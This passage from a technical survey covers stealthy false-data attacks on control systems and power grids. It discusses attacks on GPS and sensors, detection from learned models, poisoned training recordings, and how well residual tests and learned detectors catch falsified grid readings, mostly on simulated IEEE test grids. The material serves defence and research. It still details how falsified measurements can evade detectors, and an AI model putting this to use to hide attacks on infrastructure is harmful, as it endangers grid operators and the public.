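An attacker does not always need to falsify every sensor or have a model of the plant. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024) prove in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that falsifying the satellite position alone can hide an arbitrarily large deviation if the controlled drone is incrementally stable. In their model, the drone's other sensors measure its orientation and rotation, which do not depend on its position. A plant has the same weakness wherever one sensor measures a quantity that affects no other reading.

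### Limiting the harm when detection fails

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) develops a stealth criterion for linear plants in continuous time, based on how likely a whole record is with and without an attack. It does not extend the results to nonlinear plants.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* studies whether a safety monitor can still protect a system with a learned controller when some of the monitor's readings are false. The monitor switches from the unverified controller to a simple, verified one when the system gets close to its safety limit. If there is no measurement noise and the monitor intervenes only near that limit, it can guarantee safety against s falsified channels exactly when the 2s condition for resilient estimation holds for the quantity that matters for safety.

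Checking a particular property of the system is a weaker requirement than recovering its whole state. In the paper's phone-network example, an estimator that recovers the full state tolerates one falsified channel, a monitor that only checks for outages in individual cells tolerates two, and one that checks the total load tolerates three.

Trusted sensors help more because enough of them determine the state by themselves, as protected meters do in a grid. In the example, three trusted counters raised the tolerable number of falsified channels from two to six, which was all the untrusted channels.

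With too few trusted sensors, the monitor can switch whenever any state that fits the readings is too close to the limit. It then never misses a dangerous state, but an attacker who can move the system near the limit can still force it to switch.

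## What is proved when the plant model is learned from data

The guarantees for monitors and resilient estimators described so far assume that the defender has correct equations for the plant. Many operators have no such equations, but they have recordings of past readings and commands. A recording can replace the equations completely if the plant is linear, the data contain no noise, and nobody has altered the data, which is the hardest condition to check.

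### One clean recording in place of a model

In 2005, Willems and colleagues proved what engineers now call the fundamental lemma for linear plants. The lemma applies to a recording of commands and readings, cut into overlapping windows of L time steps. If the actuators can steer the whole state and the commands varied enough, the windows that the plant could produce are exactly the weighted sums of the recorded windows.

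Suppose a pump adds a chosen number of centimetres to a tank's level at each step. Over five steps the commands are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the gauge reads 10, 10, 10, 11 and 11. The recording contains four windows of two steps:

| Window | Commands | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 10, 10 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 10, 11 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 11, 11 |

Suppose the tank starts at 20 cm and the pump adds 3 cm and then nothing. Multiplying window 3 by three and subtracting window 1 gives commands 3, 0 and levels 20, 23, which is the correct prediction, obtained without an equation for the tank. No weighted sum of the windows gives levels 20, 20 with the same commands, because the level in every recorded window rises by exactly the first command, and weighted sums keep this property. A monitor that has only the recording can therefore reject those levels.

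If the pump had stayed off, every window would show a constant level, and the monitor would also reject a genuine rise. Persistent excitation rules this out. Commands are persistently exciting of order q if no fixed, nonzero weighting of q successive commands sums to zero throughout the recording. The lemma requires order n + L, where n is the number of state variables, so the tank needs order 3.

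With m actuators, this takes at least (m + 1)(n + L) − 1 steps. The tank needs five steps, and a plant with 50 state variables, five actuators and windows of 50 steps needs 599. At one step every 5 seconds, that takes about 50 minutes, so length is rarely the obstacle. Variation is harder to get, because a well-run plant stays near its set point and its commands hardly change. Operators usually have to disturb the plant on purpose to make a rich recording.

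Noise is a bigger problem because, with gauge errors of a millimetre, the four windows no longer follow one exact rule, and weighted sums of them can produce any two-step record, including the false one. Engineers therefore penalise large weights, which makes the method usable but removes the exact guarantee.

### Monitoring with clean data

An operator can also use the recorded windows to find which components are exposed. Shinohara and colleagues prove that a recording alone is enough to calculate the security index of a sensor or actuator, which is the fewest components an attacker needs to falsify it without a trace. Their algorithm searches the motions that start from rest, involve that sensor or actuator and leave every protected sensor at zero, and finds the one that involves the fewest unprotected components.

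In the tank recording, the gauge moves whenever the pump runs and at no other time, so the pump and the gauge each have an index of 2. If the operator protects the gauge, the pump's index becomes infinite, because no motion in the recording runs the pump without moving the gauge.

The result equals the model-based index exactly if the windows have length 2L, L is at least n, and the commands are persistently exciting of order n + 2L. The calculation is no easier than before, because the algorithm still tries larger and larger sets of components. The algorithm also needs noise-free data, which is a major limitation because differences between plants that are too small to see in a noisy recording can change the index abruptly. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy data to future work.

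Detection works in a similar way. Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems*, consider a monitor that receives only the readings of a noise-free linear plant, with no information about the plant's equations or where an attack might enter. The monitor learns how one window of readings leads to the next during an initial period without attacks. It then predicts each new window and raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong.

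Once it has learned from the plant's data, the monitor provably misses only attacks that leave every reading unchanged. A monitor with the exact model misses the same attacks once it has worked out the plant's state. Without a model, the monitor therefore takes longer to be ready but can detect the same attacks. In the paper's simulation of a plant with 50 state variables and ten sensors, the model-based monitor was ready after 15 steps. The data-driven one could in principle be ready after 65, but the right length for its data windows isn't known in advance, and a practical rule for choosing it took 164 steps. At one step every 5 seconds, that is nearly 14 minutes instead of 75 seconds.

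Any attack during the recording period goes undetected, because the monitor learns it as normal behaviour. Both monitors detected a single false command at step 249, but the data-driven one needed about 20 more steps before its predictions were nearly right again. The data-driven monitor also models only motions that occurred during the recording, so an ordinary disturbance that starts a new kind of motion would look like an attack.

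Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros (2025), in *Secure Data Reconstruction*, go further and use a clean recording to correct false live data. They treat both sensors and actuators as channels. If at most s channels are false, their algorithm recovers the true data provided that the recorded windows keep their full rank when any 2s channels are removed, which means that the remaining channels still determine the whole window. This condition is the counterpart of 2s-sparse observability. They prove that it is tight, meaning that if it fails, an attacker can make the algorithm return a wrong answer.

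The condition is hard to meet for commands. If a plant responds to a command only at the next step, no reading in the window reflects the last command, so the other channels cannot replace it. For noisy data, Yan and colleagues give an approximate procedure but no proof.

All of this depends on a clean recording, and Yan and colleagues state that recovery is impossible without one. *Data-Driven Identification of Attack-free Sensors in Networked Control Systems* (2023) makes the same assumption, and its extension to operators without clean data covers only delayed and replayed readings. In *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data*, Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025) identify false sensors from a partly false record, as long as it contains a long enough clean stretch. An operator might have such a stretch from tests made before the plant went online,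 but has to know from some other source that it is clean.

### When someone may have altered the recording

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, ask what an operator can conclude without that knowledge. In their setting, the operator records data from a linear plant to design a controller later. The commands and some of the sensor logs are in protected storage, but an attacker who knows everything about the plant may change the other logs in any way.

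They prove that no program can certify such a dataset as clean. Suppose the pump received the same command at every step and the recorded level rose by 1 cm each time. An ordinary tank would produce this record. So would a tank half as wide, whose level really rose by 2 cm each time, if an attacker had halved the recorded changes. Any program that accepts the clean record must also accept the false one, because the two are identical.

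The proof extends this idea to every linear plant with at least one unprotected log. Given any clean dataset that is not all zeros, Shinohara and colleagues construct a second plant that moves in the same way but differs in what one unprotected sensor measures. Falsifying that sensor's log in the right way then reproduces the first plant's dataset exactly.

The attacker needs to alter only one log, so knowing that few logs are false does not help. In resilient estimation, by contrast, a limit on the number of false sensors makes correction possible. Suppose four of five gauge logs agree and the fifth shows twice their value. An operator who knows that all five gauges report the same level in the same units can discard the fifth, but an operator who has only the data can't tell whether the fifth log is false or comes from a genuine gauge that reports in half-centimetres. Both explanations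 involve at most one false log, so a limit of one can't rule out either.

The operator also gains nothing from knowing that the plant would remain observable if any four of its gauges were removed, because that is true under both explanations. Resilient estimators rely on the matrix C, which describes what each sensor measures, and here the operator would have to learn C from data that may be falsified. In the first version of their 2025 paper, Shinohara and colleagues also derived detection conditions for operators who know that their plant is sparsely observable. By the argument above, those conditions can give certainty only if they restrict the attack or the plant in some further way.

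Any plant that fits the protected logs also fits the full dataset, because some falsification can always explain the rest. A controller designed from all the data therefore has no better worst-case guarantee than one designed from the protected logs alone. If a sensor's log is unprotected, no design based only on the stored data can guarantee that the quantity the sensor measures stays within a limit. Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting the log of every sensor involved in a hard safety limit.

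These are worst-case results, and the paper calls its all-knowing attacker unrealistic. A careless falsification may not fit any plausible plant, in which case a program could flag it. Information from outside the dataset also helps. For example, an engineer who has measured the tank's width knows which of the two tanks is real.

### Controlling the plant while the recording is in doubt

Secure DeePC, a controller by Shinohara and colleagues, uses live readings as another source of outside information. It builds on DeePC (data-enabled predictive control), which plans directly from recorded windows of commands and readings. At each step, DeePC looks for weighted sums of these windows whose opening matches the most recent commands and readings. It picks the sum whose continuation best meets the targets and applies the first commands of that continuation. With clean, rich and noise-free data,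 it issues the same commands as a predictive controller with an exact model. If the data are false, it plans for a plant that differs from the real one.

Secure DeePC starts with only the protected logs and adds a very small random signal to its commands so that the live data are varied enough to learn from. From these data, it learns to calculate the unprotected readings from recent commands and protected readings. It then applies this rule to the old recording to recover the unprotected sensors' original readings, except for the first few steps. Any difference from the stored values reveals the falsification, and the controller continues with the repaired recording.

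The simulation used a pendulum balanced on a cart, with a false log of the cart's speed. Standard DeePC lost control in all 20 runs. A controller that used only the protected logs followed its targets but exceeded the speed limit because it could not take the limit into account. Secure DeePC exceeded the limit slightly at the start and then stayed within it. Under the paper's conditions, the live data are rich enough after at most 39 steps, or about four seconds in this example.

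The method requires protected sensors that together determine the whole state. It also requires noise-free data, since noise generally prevents an exact repair. The most demanding assumption is that the live readings are genuine. If an attacker who falsified the readings on their way to storage is still falsifying them, the repair relies on false data. Yan and colleagues assume the reverse, a clean recording and false live data. Neither method handles an attacker who is active in both periods, and Shinohara and colleagues list that case as future work. An operator using either method has to be able to establish that the data from one of the two periods are genuine.

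### Attackers who act only some of the time

A different line of work limits how often the attacker acts. Kim, Fang and Lavaei (2026), in *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, assume that at each step the attacker gets an opportunity with probability p, independently of earlier steps. At each opportunity, the attacker may use the plant's full history to choose a large disturbance in a misleading direction. They write that without a limit like this, constant interference would become "a new normal" that no method could separate from the plant's own behavior.

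Their attacker disturbs the plant, for example through a false pump command, and leaves the sensors alone. The results therefore show how to learn a model from genuine readings of a disturbed plant, but do not cover readings falsified in transit.

The method predicts each reading from the commands of the last τ steps. An attack during those steps spoils the reading, so p must be below 1/(2τ) to keep more than half of the readings unspoiled on average. The estimator chooses the model with the smallest sum of prediction errors, without squaring them. Like the median of three gauges, this choice tolerates a minority of wild values. The estimator was more accurate than least squares in simulations, including one of a power grid in which only some generators had sensors.

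The estimate has an error that more data can't remove. If the effect of a disturbance shrinks to a fraction ρ of its size at every step, events from more than τ steps ago contribute an error proportional to ρ^τ. Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case no estimator can do better, but their proof uses attacks that grow with the length of the recording. It is an open question whether the same limit holds for attacks of bounded size.

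A longer memory reduces this error but lowers the attack probability that the method tolerates. The table shows the memory needed to reduce ρ^τ to 0.001 and the attack probabilities that the conditions of two methods permit. The last column is for the newer method in *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026).

| Share of a disturbance left after one step (ρ) | Memory needed (τ) | Limit on p, Kim and colleagues | Limit on p, Kim and Lavaei |
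|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 steps | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 66 steps | 0.76% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 688 steps | 0.07% | 1% |

For the slowest plant, the older method tolerates about one attacked step in 1,400, or one every two hours at 5 seconds per step. Many tanks and reservoirs are at least this slow. Both methods also need a plant that settles on its own, so neither covers the unstable plants in which a hidden attack can do the most harm.

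Kim and Lavaei reach the higher limits by assuming more about the plant. It must be linear, and the operator must know C. Attacks may enter only through a few channels that the designer chooses, which in practice means securing all the others. There can be no more of these channels than sensors. The estimator looks for a combination of sensors that responds to the latest attack but not to earlier ones. If p is below one half, attacks don't affect this combination at most steps, so the estimator can fit the model to those steps.

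For this to work, a new attack has to affect the readings differently from the lingering effects of older ones. If the estimator can separate the effects of the last j steps, the error is proportional to (ρ/(1 − p))ʲ. Kim and Lavaei note that j can grow as more data come in. But in most plants, separating j steps takes at least j sensors per attack channel, so the number of sensors also limits the accuracy. With ten sensors and one channel, the smallest this factor can be is about 0.003 for ρ = 0.5 and p = 10%, and about 0.58 for ρ = 0.9 and p = 5%.

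A second experiment used the estimate to discard attacked steps and then fitted an ordinary least-squares model to the rest. This gave an accurate model only with a very strict threshold, a relative residual below one millionth for nine steps in a row. Looser settings let attacked data through and gave inaccurate models. The strict threshold is possible because the simulated plant has no ordinary noise. Noise in a real gauge would push the residual above the threshold at almost every step, so the operator would have to loosen it or have no data left.

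### Deep networks

None of these methods comes with a guarantee when the plant model is a deep network. Kim and colleagues come closest, because they allow nonlinear plants, and one of their simulated plants is built much like a neural network. But their model is a weighted sum of functions that the designer fixes in advance, and only the weights are learned from data. Their analysis relies on the fact that finding the best weights is a convex problem. The proof does not cover deep networks, because training them also changes the functions themselves.

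*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) describes a machine-learning method that removes attacked readings before they reach an estimator, even if the attacker switches to different sensors at every step. The method is trained only on unattacked data. The authors found no suitable measured data to test it on, and they leave attacks on the training data to later work.

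The impossibility result does apply to deep networks. Shinohara and colleagues define a detector as any function of the stored data and a design rule as any procedure that turns the data into a controller, which includes training a network. Allowing nonlinear plants only adds to the plants that could have produced the same data, so a larger network or longer training on the same logs cannot remove the uncertainty about which plant produced them. If the narrow tank's log shows rises of 1 cm where the level really rose by 2 cm, a detector trained on that log will learn the false rises as normal and may raise an alarm at real ones.

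## Simulated power grids: learned detectors against residual tests

The proofs do not show how much a trained detector adds to the residual test that control rooms already run. Researchers have mostly studied this on simulated grids, because records of real falsified readings are not public. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) attributes this to security and confidentiality, and makes its data by altering readings simulated from New York load records. The results of such studies depend on the simulated grid and how the researchers falsify the readings.

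### The IEEE test systems

Many of these simulations, including several in earlier sections, use the IEEE test systems, which are small public grid models named for their number of buses, usually between 14 and 300. The 14-bus model represents part of the American Electric Power system in the US Midwest in February 1962, according to the University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999). An engineer at the university typed it in from a photocopy in 1993. The 118-bus model represents part of the same system in December 1962, according to the university's *118 Bus Power Flow Test Case*. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports in *A Real-Time Operations Manual for the IEEE 118 Bus Transmission Model* (2023) that more than 9,000 papers refer to the 118-bus model.

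In a typical study, a program distributes a record of electricity demand across the grid's buses, solves the power-flow equations for each moment, calculates what every meter would read and adds random errors. The researchers then alter some sets of readings and count how many raise an alarm. Unlike control room operators, they know exactly which readings are false.

*Electric Grids Repository for Power System Analysis* (2024) reports that the 14-, 30- and 57-bus models have no limits on how much power a line may carry, and that the limits in the 118-bus model are made up. The 118-bus model also lacks information that operators use, such as how fast generators can change their output. Simulations on these grids can show whether false readings pass a test, but they provide much weaker evidence about whether those readings would lead operators to overload a line.

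### The linear model and the exact equations

The linear model of a grid assumes that all voltages are at their normal values and that the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. The exact equations, called the AC (alternating current) model, are curved. They also cover reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth in each cycle without delivering energy. For a line without losses and with normal voltages at both ends, the active power P and the reactive power Q are

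P = b sin θ

Q = b(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle difference and b is a constant of the line.

Suppose b is 1 and the line has one meter for P and one for Q, each with a typical error of 0.01. As θ changes, the possible pairs of readings trace part of a circle, because P² + (1 − Q)² = 1. The residual test measures how far the actual pair lies from that circle. At θ = 10°, the genuine readings without meter errors are P = 0.174 and Q = 0.015.

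According to the linear model, raising θ by another 10° adds 0.175 to P and leaves Q unchanged, so false readings that follow this model are P = 0.348 and Q = 0.015. This pair lies 0.045 from the circle, so J is about 20, well above the threshold of 6.6 for one spare reading. If the false change is only 1°, the pair lies 0.003 from the circle, J is 0.1, and there is no alarm.

Results on whole grids agree with this example. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) explains that an AC estimator detects false data built on the linear model if the change is large enough. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) found that smaller changes often go undetected. The AC test in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) stopped flagging such data only when the simulated attacker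 knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout.

The exact equations make falsification harder but not impossible. False readings that satisfy them correspond to another possible state of the grid, so the residual stays the same, as it does under the linear model for changes in the column space of H. Hoque and colleagues confirmed this on the 14-bus grid with 72 meters and 27 state variables. J averaged 43.6 with and without the false data, although one voltage angle in the estimate was wrong by 4°. On the 118-bus grid, J was 417 in both cases, below the threshold of 539.

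### Readings close to a possible state

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the circle to a whole grid. The possible readings of error-free meters form a curved surface in a space with one dimension per meter. J is the squared distance from a set of readings to that surface, in units of meter error. Any set close enough to the surface passes the test, however it was produced.

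They then tested whether an attacker could stay near the surface without the grid's equations. They trained a model on past readings, without the grid's line parameters, and used it to falsify readings on simulated grids of 14, 30, 39, 57, 118 and 200 buses. Each grid had 1,440 sets of readings, with demand profiles from a Pittsburgh utility and meter errors of 2%.

The chi-squared test and a learned detector checked the results. The learned detector used reconstruction error, like the autoencoder for water plants. Both detectors had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

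| Size of the falsification (standard size = 1) | Alarms from the chi-squared test | Alarms from the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 5.4% |

Random alarms at a rate of 5% would have done about as well. The learned detector flagged fewer falsified sets than the chi-squared test at every size, and in most rows it flagged falsified sets less often than genuine ones. Xiao and Weng explain that the learned detector checks consistency from data alone and does not explicitly use the grid's equations.

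Two results are more encouraging for defenders. The falsified readings passed less often when the attacker had fewer past readings to train on, so archives of old measurements, which utilities now often send to outside analytics companies, deserve protection too. On the 14-bus grid, the pass rate dropped sharply once the attacker could alter fewer than a certain number of meters.

The paper's theorem assumes that the trained model reproduces every set of readings exactly, including the random errors. A network that compresses its input cannot do that, so the evidence comes mainly from the simulations. Xiao and Weng conclude that detector design alone cannot overcome the limit. Their conclusion holds for detectors that judge one set of readings by its distance from the surface. They treat detectors that use the history of the readings as a separate approach and did not test them.

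### Readings that are too clean

Even a single set of readings can contain evidence of falsification that the standard test ignores. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) studied three published methods that replace genuine readings with model-generated ones. A model trained to minimise squared error cannot predict random meter errors, so it tends towards the average reading for given conditions, and its output contains less noise than real readings. Since the residual normally consists of noise, J is too small, and the standard test raises an alarm only when J is too large.

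To remedy this, they add a lower threshold. The two-sided test raises an alarm if J falls outside the middle 95% of its values on clean data. On the 118-bus grid, the median J was 355 for genuine readings and between 8 and 16 for machine-made ones.

| Grid | Standard test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 1–5% detected | 89–93% detected |
| 118 buses | 2–5% detected | 99% detected |

Both tests had false-alarm rates of 4 to 4.5%. They used the same statistic, so the improvement came entirely from the decision rule and its calibration.

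Three standard anomaly detectors, trained on normal data and given the full list of residuals, flagged at most 6% of the machine-made readings, about the same rate as for normal ones. These detectors score a reading by its distance from normal data, and the machine-made readings' residuals lie unusually close to the centre. A neural network trained to recognise false data of the column-space type scored almost perfectly on that type but detected none of the machine-made readings.

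The two-sided test's detection rate fell to between 70% and 88% when the meter errors were correlated or not normally distributed. Liu, Wu and Liu do not consider attackers who adapt to a residual test. Xiao and Weng falsify readings by altering genuine ones instead of replacing them, so the two-sided test's success does not show that it would catch their false data.

### A forecasting model as a second detector

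A monitor that uses earlier readings has more evidence, so the general limits on what it can detect are higher. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) built such a monitor without training any model on data from the plant. They used TimesFM, which Google trained on billions of data points from many fields to predict the next values in a series.

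The detector uses TimesFM to forecast each sensor's next reading from its last 50 or 100 readings. During a clean period, it records how large the forecast errors normally are and how the errors of different sensors vary together. It then applies a chi-squared test to the forecast errors at each step, and excludes any reading that triggers an alarm from the window for later forecasts. The detector runs alongside a conventional one that uses the plant's equations.

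The first test plant was a simulated mass on a spring with three sensors. The second was a 14-bus grid whose 34 readings were the frequency at each bus and the power on each of the 20 lines. On both plants, the attacker either replayed old readings on all sensors or used exact knowledge of the plant to mislead the estimator while staying under the conventional detector's threshold.

| Plant and attack | Conventional detector | TimesFM detector |
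|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring, replay | Alarms at three steps only | Continuous alarms from 20 steps after the start |
| Mass on a spring, model-based attack | Alarms no more often than normal | Detects the attack |
| 14-bus grid, replay | Alarms only at the beginning | Alarms throughout |
| 14-bus grid, model-based attack | No alarms | Detects the attack in all trials |

Each setting had 20 trials on the spring and 10 on the grid. The results show that a detector with no knowledge of the plant can catch attacks designed against a detector that has the plant's exact equations. It is much less certain how far the results carry over to an operating grid.

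Some of the test conditions were favourable. The spring had no random disturbances, so its past readings almost determined its future ones, and the paper's grid equations include no changes in demand. The grid test replayed a recording of only 11 steps of 0.02 seconds each, so the false data repeated more than four times a second. A replay of an hour of normal operation would be harder to notice. The spring test replayed 21 steps, about one full swing of the spring, so the false readings were nearly true at first. The conventional detector's failure to raise an alarm therefore matters less than it seems to.

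The sustained alarms also need careful interpretation. If a rejected reading is left out of the window and not replaced, the next forecast starts from old data, which can trigger another alarm. The same would apply to false alarms.

False alarms are a problem on the grid even at the conventional detector's target rate of 0.1% per step, which at 50 steps a second means one every 20 seconds on average. Anand and colleagues say the TimesFM detector's rate was slightly elevated because it had only 200 clean steps to learn from. If its target was also 0.1% and its forecast errors were normally distributed, estimating how the 34 errors vary together from so few steps would raise the actual rate to nearly 3%.

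In these main tests, the attacker does not know the second detector exists. Anand and colleagues compare this to the secret signal in watermarking. A watermark can stay secret, but Google has published TimesFM, so an attacker who suspects its use could run the same model.

They therefore tested an attacker who could query the second detector and had to stay under both thresholds. The average error the attacker could cause in the state estimate fell from 0.637 to 0.007, with the mass starting at a displacement of 1. This is promising, but the test covered one sensor on the spring, ten trials and one search method with 20 rounds, and it did not include the grid. The paper proves which false data do the most harm while staying under the conventional detector's threshold, but it has no theorem about the TimesFM detector. It lists attackers with query access as important future work.

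In a further experiment, the spring's only sensor was falsified, and when the detector raised an alarm, the estimator replaced the reading with TimesFM's forecast. This reduced the estimator's error. No estimator can correct a plant's only sensor from the current data alone, by the theorem on resilient estimation. The forecasts helped because they came from earlier, genuine readings of a plant without disturbances. On a real grid, they would become less useful as an attack continued, because demand would move away from the forecast.

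### Headers, residuals and both together

Hoque and colleagues compared detectors that use different data about the same grid. Each message between a substation and the control centre has a header, which shows who sent it, when, and what type of message it is, and a payload, which contains values such as a power flow. Headers can reveal unusual traffic but do not contain these values.

One experiment measured how much headers reveal, using recorded traffic in IEC 104, a protocol for controlling grids remotely. The traffic was split into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained an attack. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, classified each window from its headers. The table gives its recall, the share of attacked windows it flagged.

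| Attack | Recall |
|---|---|
| Blocking of reports | 0.98 |
| Replay of messages | 0.87 |
| Interception and alteration between sender and receiver | 0.35 |
| Impersonation of a device | 0.32 |
| Change of a value | 0.11 |

The false-alarm rate was 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, which Hoque and colleagues consider unacceptable for a control room. Attacks that disturb the pattern of traffic are easy to detect from the headers, but an attack that only changes a number leaves the headers almost unchanged. A larger model would not help, because the changed number is not in its input.

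The next experiment added physical data, using a simulated 14-bus grid with linear equations. One detector used simulated header data, another used the residuals, and a third used both. One attack disturbed the traffic, another changed values without knowledge of the grid, and a third changed values in a way that fitted the grid's equations completely.

| Data used | Disturbed traffic | Inconsistent false values | Fully consistent false values |
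|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

All three detectors had false-alarm rates of about 6%, so a recall of 0.06 or 0.07 is no better than chance. Combining the two sources catches everything that either catches alone, but none of the three detects the fully consistent falsification. Both the traffic and the grid were simulated, so this part of the study is a check under controlled conditions.

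The same simulation varied how much of the falsified data the attacker could make consistent. Attackers with partial knowledge of the grid were the easiest to detect, because they made large changes that did not fit together. The residual test failed to detect the attack only when the attacker had complete knowledge of the grid.

### How the test data affect the score

A detector's score also depends on how researchers divide their data into training and test sets. Hoque and colleagues examined this on a different public dataset of recorded traffic and electrical measurements from a smart-grid testbed. Its 1,529 half-second windows cover normal operation and five attacks, including false data injection. They report macro-F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and averages the result over the six classes. A perfect score is 1.

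The random forest scored 0.96 when the windows were shuffled, but the training set then often contained the window just before or after a test window, which looks almost the same. Keeping stretches of time together reduced the score to 0.93. Training only on earlier data and testing on later data, the situation a real detector always faces, gave an average score of 0.88 over eight cut-off points, ranging from 0.77 to 0.97.

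The scores of four other types of model also fell by 0.05 to 0.12. A network that received five successive windows, and so made the most use of the order of events, had the highest score on shuffled data (0.99) and the largest drop, to 0.87. On time-ordered data, the four nonlinear models scored within 0.03 of one another, so the choice of test affected the score more than the choice among those models. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) also warns that evaluation choices can decide the outcome of such comparisons.

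Even the score of 0.88 is probably too high, because each attack in the dataset comes from its own recording session, and a model can learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores as upper limits. The forest also detected every window with false data in one test, but those readings were easy to spot because their current fluctuated about 11 standard deviations more than normal.

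### Forecasts against the usual operating range

A fully consistent falsification does not show up in the residual, but the estimated state may still be unusual. Hoque and colleagues built two tests on this idea, using a full AC estimator and demand that changed over time. They set the thresholds on normal data, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate for each test.

The temporal test forecasts the next estimate of a voltage angle from its recent trend and keeps a cumulative sum of the forecast errors. On the 14-bus grid, it detected a sudden false change almost as soon as it started. But if the false change grows slowly, the trend follows it, the forecast errors stay small, and the test may never raise an alarm.

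The operating-range test uses the fact that changes in demand move the whole grid in a few typical ways. For example, if two neighbouring angles normally rise and fall together, an estimate in which only one has risen is unusual, even if it rose slowly. The test applies principal component analysis to estimates from normal operation to find the main directions in which they vary. It then measures how much of the current estimate lies outside those directions. On the 14-bus grid, six directions were enough for 27 state variables, and on the 118-bus grid, eight were enough for 235.

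On the 14-bus grid, the operating-range test detected all 50 falsified records at every speed tested. Results on the 118-bus grid were weaker at the slowest speed. The combined test in the table uses whichever of the two scores is higher relative to its threshold.

| False change per step | Temporal test | Operating-range test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° and 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
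| 0.05° | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 14% | 48% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate on normal records | 6.7% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The first three rows give the share of falsified records that each test detected, out of 50 at each speed. The operating-range test detected more than the temporal test at low speeds and produced fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 90 normal records, so a single alarm corresponds to 1.1%.

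The comparison partly mixes speed with size, because each record had 40 steps and a slow change was still small when the record ended. On the 14-bus grid, a change of about 0.36° was enough to push the operating-range score three standard deviations above normal, and the slowest falsification reached about 0.46° by the end. Hoque and colleagues suspect a similar explanation for the 118-bus result, but they have not measured the corresponding size for that grid. If they are right, a longer record would give the operating-range test more chances to detect a slow change, because the change keeps growing.

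The operating-range test has a different weakness: it cannot detect a false state that stays within the grid's usual pattern, as earlier work had shown for tests of this type. On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who changes only one angle cannot hide most of the change, because on average 88% of it (in standardised units) lies outside the usual directions. An attacker who coordinates changes at several buses can hide more, but the study did not simulate one. Its demand patterns were also synthetic. Real demand varies more across days and seasons, so a test trained on one month may raise false alarms in another, or need a wider range that lets more false data through.

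### Using what the residual leaves out

The residual contains only the disagreement between the meters, and a fully consistent falsification changes only the state. A learned detector that uses the residual of one set of readings therefore gets no information about the falsification. The temporal test and the TimesFM detector compare the readings with earlier ones, while the operating-range test compares the state with its usual values. Both kinds of comparison can expose a consistent falsification, because some states that the grid's equations allow are unlikely at a given moment.

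Another experiment by Hoque and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a random forest on raw readings from the linear 14-bus model, half genuine and half containing fully consistent false data. The forest's macro-F1 was about 0.95, while the detector that used residuals had done no better than chance on the same type of false data. The raw readings contain the state, and in that simulation the false states differed enough from the genuine ones for the forest to separate them.

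That advantage disappeared when the simulated attacker could query the forest and choose among physically possible states, and macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a variant in which some lines had no meters, the forest detected only 26% of the false sets. Retraining it with examples from such an attacker raised this to 53% but somewhat reduced its accuracy on ordinary data.

Detectors that learn the usual operating points also depend on the grid's layout staying the same. In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested the effect of switching lines in or out. A network trained on raw readings from one layout of the 14-bus grid had an F1 score of 0.75 on machine-generated false data from the same layout, and zero on the other layouts. Training it on up to ten layouts raised its score on new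 layouts only to about 0.5.

A small network that received only J scored above 0.99 before and after the switch. The state estimator calculates J using the current layout, and for normal readings its distribution depends only on the number of spare readings. On grids of up to 118 buses, the average score on new layouts stayed above 0.98. This detector works because machine-made readings are too clean, so it would miss a falsification that leaves J unchanged. The underlying rule also needs a good model of the meter errors. When the errors were correlated, the F1 score of a version trained without attack examples fell from about 0.96 to 0.64.

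## Test plants and recorded data: how learned detectors perform

A test plant is a small working installation for research. Its pumps and sensors are real, so they wear and drift, whereas a simulated grid contains only the disturbances its designers thought of. Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021) explain in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* that researchers rely on test plants because operators seldom share recordings and a staged attack could damage a plant in use.

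### The SWaT recording and its relatives

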